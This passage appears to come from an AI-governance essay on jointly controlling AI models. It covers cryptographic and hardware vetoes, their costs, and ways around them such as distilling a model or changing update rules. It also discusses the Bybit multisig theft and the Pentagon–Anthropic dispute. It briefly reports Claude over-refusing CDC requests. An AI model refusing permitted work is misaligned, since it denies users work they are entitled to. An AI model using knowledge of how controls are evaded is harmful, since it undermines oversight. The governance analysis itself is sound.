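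Participants in this scheme cannot take the model away, but, more importantly for Direction 25, they also cannot stop it. Several of them hold copies of each part so that the system survives when someone drops out. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which discusses training across networks of this kind, calls this difficulty the "No-Off Problem". Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help people host harmful AI services without fear of a takedown. A consortium could restore the veto by giving each part to only one member, but then a single broken computer could also stop the model.

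*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger guarantees for a more lopsided arrangement. Its method, designed to prevent theft, divides the computation between a trusted machine and an untrusted one. The paper proves that the untrusted machine learns nothing useful about the protected weights if it follows the protocol. The owner of the trusted machine has a real veto, but the owner of the untrusted one may be replaced by another supplier if they refuse to help.

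### What cryptography costs now

Multi-party computation has become much faster since 2018, but it is still slow for language models. *Comet* (2025) reports that each of two models with about 7 billion parameters took over an hour to produce 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and spent more than 90% of that time on communication. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for a three-party system running a model of similar size, and about eight minutes for a two-party system. With homomorphic encryption, a single pass through BERT-base, a far smaller language model from 2018, took about ten minutes.

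The best recent result is a good deal quicker. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, ran a 64-token pass through the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in about nine seconds, with one graphics processor for each of two parties. One pass is enough to produce the next token, so this is roughly thirty times as fast as five minutes per token, although the set-ups differ. There are three catches for anyone who wants to share control:

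- Each pass uses up 134 gigabytes of random material, which somebody has to prepare beforehand. A third party who did this job could join with either of the other two to read the secret values.
- The speed depends on a fast connection. BERT-base took 1.1 seconds in their tests, but they project about ten seconds over a wide-area network, which is what two rival institutes in different cities would have.
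- The system treats the model's weights as public by default and hides only the user's input. If both parties know the weights, either can run the model alone and a refusal stops nothing.

Much research on private computation shares this last feature, because its aim is to protect users' data. A governance scheme has to keep the weights secret from every party, which makes the large matrix multiplications more demanding. It also has to work when somebody cheats, whereas most of these systems are designed for parties that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, finds that most tests use models no larger than BERT and that delays remain orders of magnitude longer than for ordinary computation. All these figures are for running a finished model. Training one this way would be far more demanding,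 and Martic and colleagues wanted consent for every training step as well.

Parties who need a veto only over rare decisions can avoid most of this overhead by encrypting the weights once, splitting the key, and combining their shares when they all agree to run the model. But whoever runs the computer then has a decrypted copy and can run the model again without the others, unless the weights are decrypted somewhere that person cannot read them.

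### Chips that need several keys

A trusted execution environment is meant to provide such a place. Each party sends its share of the key only after checking the chip's evidence that it is running the agreed program. The program can decrypt the weights inside the protected area, block their export, and stop unless it receives fresh signatures every day. The approval rule is a few lines of code, so requiring approval from three of five parties is as easy as requiring it from all five.

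This method slows large models far less than the others do. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput when running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chips. But the parties have to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in these environments, and that Nvidia did not claim that its version withstands sophisticated physical tampering. That is a serious weakness if Alpha keeps the chips in its own building and Beta has only a key.

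*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, to build the approval rule into the hardware. Each AI chip would be sealed in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that controls what goes in and out. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The owners could configure the chips so that a large training run needs the approval of several states. Changing the rules would require signatures from certain key states or from a large majority of participants.

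Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips could stop working unless they receive a signed update about every three months. If updates need several states' signatures, enough refusals would eventually stop every chip in the system. This power is much broader than a veto over one model, and it raises Critch and Krueger's worry about blackmail again on a larger scale. Petrie and Aarne add that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates, which creates the same loophole as the power to revoke a stakeholder's key.

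No one has built the full design, although a prototype monitors chips through their power use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Retrofitting would be quicker, for example by replacing the network card that links a chip to the rest of the data centre. Even a finished system would not bind a country that can make its own chips, because the country could go back to making ordinary ones.

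*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considers a similar scheme, in which several parties use digital votes and vetoes to control a "start switch" for risky training runs. It describes the idea as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Part of the concern is that each party with a veto could block technical advances and would gain enormous power. This concern applies less to a veto over one jointly owned model, since the other owners could still build a different one.

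### What a veto holder cannot see or stop

A party can be essential to a computation without knowing what it is for. In multi-party computation, each party sees numbers that look random, so Beta could help Alpha plan a cyberattack without noticing. Ma and colleagues say that private computation may make abuse harder to monitor, and suggest controlling who has access and checking outputs where the system reveals them. Model splitting makes misuse easier to notice when there are only two parties. Alice needs the input to run the first layer, so she can object to a request, and Bob obtains the output from the last layer, so he can object to an answer. A third party with a layer in the middle would see only intermediate numbers, which are hard to interpret.

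Even a veto holder who sees everything may not know enough to decide. Petrie and colleagues note that a chip cannot determine whether someone using it to find flaws in a computer system plans to repair or exploit them. The parties could require a written purpose with each request, but a veto holder would then have to judge whether it was true, and the cryptography does not help with that.

A refusal also stops only the shared copy of the model. If Alpha obtained the complete weights, for example during a test before the parties divided the model, it can run them without asking the others. Alpha can also use approved sessions to collect the model's answers and train a new model to imitate them (distillation). Long and colleagues cite earlier work that copied translation systems this way without access to their weights. The parties can limit the number of queries, but this also makes the shared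 model less useful to them.

Withdrawing a key also does not undo what an AI agent has already done, such as sending a message, transferring money or installing software on another computer. Installed software can even keep running without the model. The parties would therefore need to require approval before such actions as well as before the model starts, and to decide which actions are serious enough to wait for several people.

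## Joint authorization in practice

The oldest large-scale experience with joint authorization comes from nuclear weapons. United States military rules require at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical controls, and each must be able to recognize a wrong or forbidden step by the other. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their launch switches at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

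Requiring both officers to turn their keys guards against a rogue officer, but it gives the officers no say in policy. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the crew's job is to carry out an authentic order.

Britain and the United States came closer to Direction 25 with the Thor missiles they based in England around 1960. A British officer held the key that launched the missile, and an American officer held the key that armed its warhead, so a nuclear launch required the consent of both governments. The United States wanted Britain's sites within range of the Soviet Union, and Britain wanted the American missiles.

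### The Bybit theft

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept some of its funds in a "cold wallet", a store that is normally offline, and required at least three signatures to move money out of it. In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, attackers working for North Korea emptied the wallet of more than $1.4 billion on 21 February 2025 without stealing any of the signers' keys.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct how the attack worked. Bybit's signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by a supplier, Safe{Wallet}. The attackers broke into the computer of one of the supplier's developers and added code to the page. The code did nothing for other customers, but when a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, it saved a copy of the transfer, sent a different instruction to be signed, and then restored the original details.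 The signer therefore gave a genuine signature to an instruction that the page had never shown them.

The wallet is a small program that follows the code at an address kept in one storage slot. The instruction replaced that address with the address of the attackers' code instead of making a payment. The three people who approved it didn't realize that it would end the three-signature rule and let the attackers take everything without anyone else's approval.

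Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the same falsified page, showing the correct address. Their errors were correlated, so a fourth signer looking at that page would probably have signed too. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also concludes that the signers probably relied on a single interface, and recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer.

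The signers had one other source of evidence, the small devices that held their keys, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved the transaction without checking the full details there. Those details would have been hard to interpret. Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and false requests both consisted largely of long strings of characters, and some devices could not display the contents in readable form. The most suspicious sign was an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had used it legitimately the month before.

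Rivas and colleagues suggest two remedies that would also suit a committee overseeing an AI system. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet limited to ordinary transfers, and an automatic service could have checked each transaction against a fixed policy before it went through. The equivalent for Alpha and Beta would be to ensure that signatures collected for a routine test can never authorize replacing the software that counts signatures.

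### Two employees and one company

Some AI companies already use joint authorization to protect model weights. In 2024, OpenAI described a rule requiring more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included two-party authorization for access to weights when it tightened its security in May 2025.

These rules make theft harder because a spy who has recruited one employee, or a hacker who has taken over one account, still needs a second person to agree. They protect much less against misuse by the company itself, because both employees answer to the same managers, who can tell them to approve a request or replace them if they refuse. Wu and colleagues' method of counting independent parties would treat people under common control as one party. A company with such a rule is still a single stakeholder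 in ARCHES's sense, just as the United States is when two of its officers turn their keys.

The rules also apply to people who want to access the weights, for example to copy them. They do not require two people to approve each use of the model, which answers customers without anyone's approval. To turn the rules into shareable execution control, the company would have to have an outsider give the second approval, and require that approval for running the weights as well as copying them.

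### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon refused to give an outsider, in this case the developer, a say over how it used an AI system. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that restricted some uses. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

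Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He told them that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from defense work, or use emergency legislation to compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

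The term "veto power" overstated Anthropic's control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. In ARCHES's terms, Anthropic had no control over execution, only a promise that the Pentagon wanted to be released from.

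Anthropic did have influence through training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. The refusals show that training lets a developer block a use without anyone at the company considering the particular case.

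The two courts that ruled on the dispute considered different parts of this influence. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, and that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the law Hegseth had used. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access deployed systems through a back door. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

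On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It also held that Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not matter, because the company shapes each new version of Claude by training it, and the Pentagon cannot go on using old versions "trapped in amber". This does not contradict the California court's findings about access, which concerned models already in use. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with that court's conclusions under the narrower law.

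Judge Karen Henderson dissented. As ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the September ruling stands, alongside the California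 judgment on the other designation.

One serious argument for the Pentagon's side, made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-essential system. One Pentagon official worried that Anthropic might disable its software after an Anthropic executive questioned its use in a military operation, though Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The department also gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently could not stop using the model immediately. This is the hold-up problem again, and reserving shutdown powers for trustworthy institutions does little to solve it when the two parties disagree about which of them is trustworthy.

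The appeals ruling is discouraging for Direction 25. If a supplier's ability to change the next version counts as a security risk, a key that could stop the current version would presumably count as a bigger one. The Pentagon could still agree to such an arrangement, but it had little reason to. Unlike Alpha in its bargain with Beta, Anthropic had no comparable check to offer in return for the limits it wanted, and other suppliers were offering similar technology without conditions.

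### Two proposals to spread authority

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers and officials can make a coup fail by refusing to cooperate, which gives them an informal joint veto. If AI systems can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, even when the request comes from the developer's own leaders or a head of state. They also want auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and developers to share powerful capabilities among several independent parties.

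Under this proposal, the AI system's refusal would be the immediate check on a coup, and no person would need to authorize it. Sharing capabilities would add protection because a legislature with access to the same models as the president could detect a plot and resist it. But the legislature could not switch off the president's copy, so this is more a counterweight than a form of shared control, and it depends on the parties staying roughly equal.

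The refusals could conflict with the September ruling, in which the appeals majority counted Claude's built-in restrictions among the reasons it might be unreliable for military operations. A model that refuses to help a president seize power has to judge whether an order is lawful, and a government that dislikes the model's judgement could call the model a supply chain risk. A legislature could prevent this by requiring the refusals by law, so that they no longer look like one company's preferences.

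Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause but wants restrictions at an earlier stage, while models are being developed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training by the leading developers. Companies would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

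A large training run would then need the consent of both the developer, which can already decide not to start, and the government, which could forbid it. This is joint authorization between independent institutions, and it applies before the system exists, which is early enough even for a system that might turn out to be prepotent. But Anthropic would gain no power over the government's use of the resulting system, and rival companies and other countries would have no veto.

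A government that can block training could threaten to do so unless a developer drops its limits on military use. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin found that officials had already used weaker tools to punish Anthropic for its criticism. A separate agency with published criteria and quick access to the courts would make such threats harder, though not impossible.

### Whether institutions can cope unaided

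All these cases bear on an unresolved disagreement in ARCHES about how much technical preparation society needs before powerful AI systems have many owners. Critch and Krueger describe three views. On the optimistic view, people who have learned to delegate safely to single AI systems will manage the rest through ordinary diplomacy and regulation. For example, governments signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and a loosely organized community of engineers created and governs the internet's basic protocols.

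On the pessimistic view, institutions will struggle unless researchers have prepared technical solutions in advance. Critch and Krueger cite the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from competing trading algorithms, and the First World War, in which commanders had not worked out how to fight with the weapons they had. They argue for a third view, which they call precautionary, that supports preparing even without a forecast. They add that pessimism is most useful when it leads people to prevent the problems they predict.

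Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was closer to the optimists in 2020. He thought the risks from many people and systems interacting were about as important as the risk of a single system pursuing the wrong aims, and that far fewer people were working on them. But he expected governance and regulation to deal with them, because humanity had solved such problems before without relying much on technical research.

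Krueger replied that the same institutions were failing on climate change and were not built to keep up with rapid technological progress. Shah accepted that this counted against his view, though less than Krueger thought, and pointed to things that American institutions do well, such as supplying electricity and avoiding nuclear war. Krueger also asked him to imagine that everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly agreed with Krueger about what would happen, but did not find the example persuasive, because nearly all his reasons for optimism assume no such sudden jump, though they do not assume that progress stays at its current pace.

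The version in ARCHES is milder. Ten years from now, half of humanity becomes able to think a thousand times faster, and Critch and Krueger say the result could be wonderful as well as disastrous. But the change is still a jump, so the scenario tests only the case that Shah had set aside. In practice, he disagrees with them about whether institutions can keep up with progress that is fast but continuous.

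Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a related objection in the comments on Critch's follow-up to ARCHES. He argued that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, firms and governments can use them too and keep coordinating as they do now. He thought the most useful preparation was to improve those institutions directly, and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. Critch answered that strengthening every user does not make society as a whole healthier. He wanted AI systems whose structure makes them transparent and visibly fair to outsiders, because otherwise people will fight over what the systems are doing.

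The history of nuclear weapons supports Shah less than it seems to. Governments decided who should be able to launch, but they needed engineers to enforce that decision. From the early 1960s the United States fitted weapons in Europe with locks that required a code from the American command. The Montreal Protocol also needed chemists to find substitutes for the banned substances. In both cases governments led and technical work made their decisions enforceable, which fits the precautionary view.

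Bybit's signature scheme worked as designed, but the company had no trustworthy way to see what it was signing. After the theft, Safe{Wallet} added checks that each signature matches the transaction it accompanies. These checks took ordinary engineering and no new cryptography, so somebody could have added them earlier.

The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence for Shah and Christiano. The parties disagreed about who should decide, and no arrangement of keys could have settled that. Courts could settle it, at least provisionally, and they issued two reasoned judgments within seven months of the designation. Krueger could answer that seven months is a long time in AI. By August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, and in late November the courts were still considering who may limit military use.

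Amodei's proposal would need both kinds of work. Only a legislature can give a government the power to block training, but to use it, officials must be able to tell which training runs are dangerous and whether a company has stopped one.
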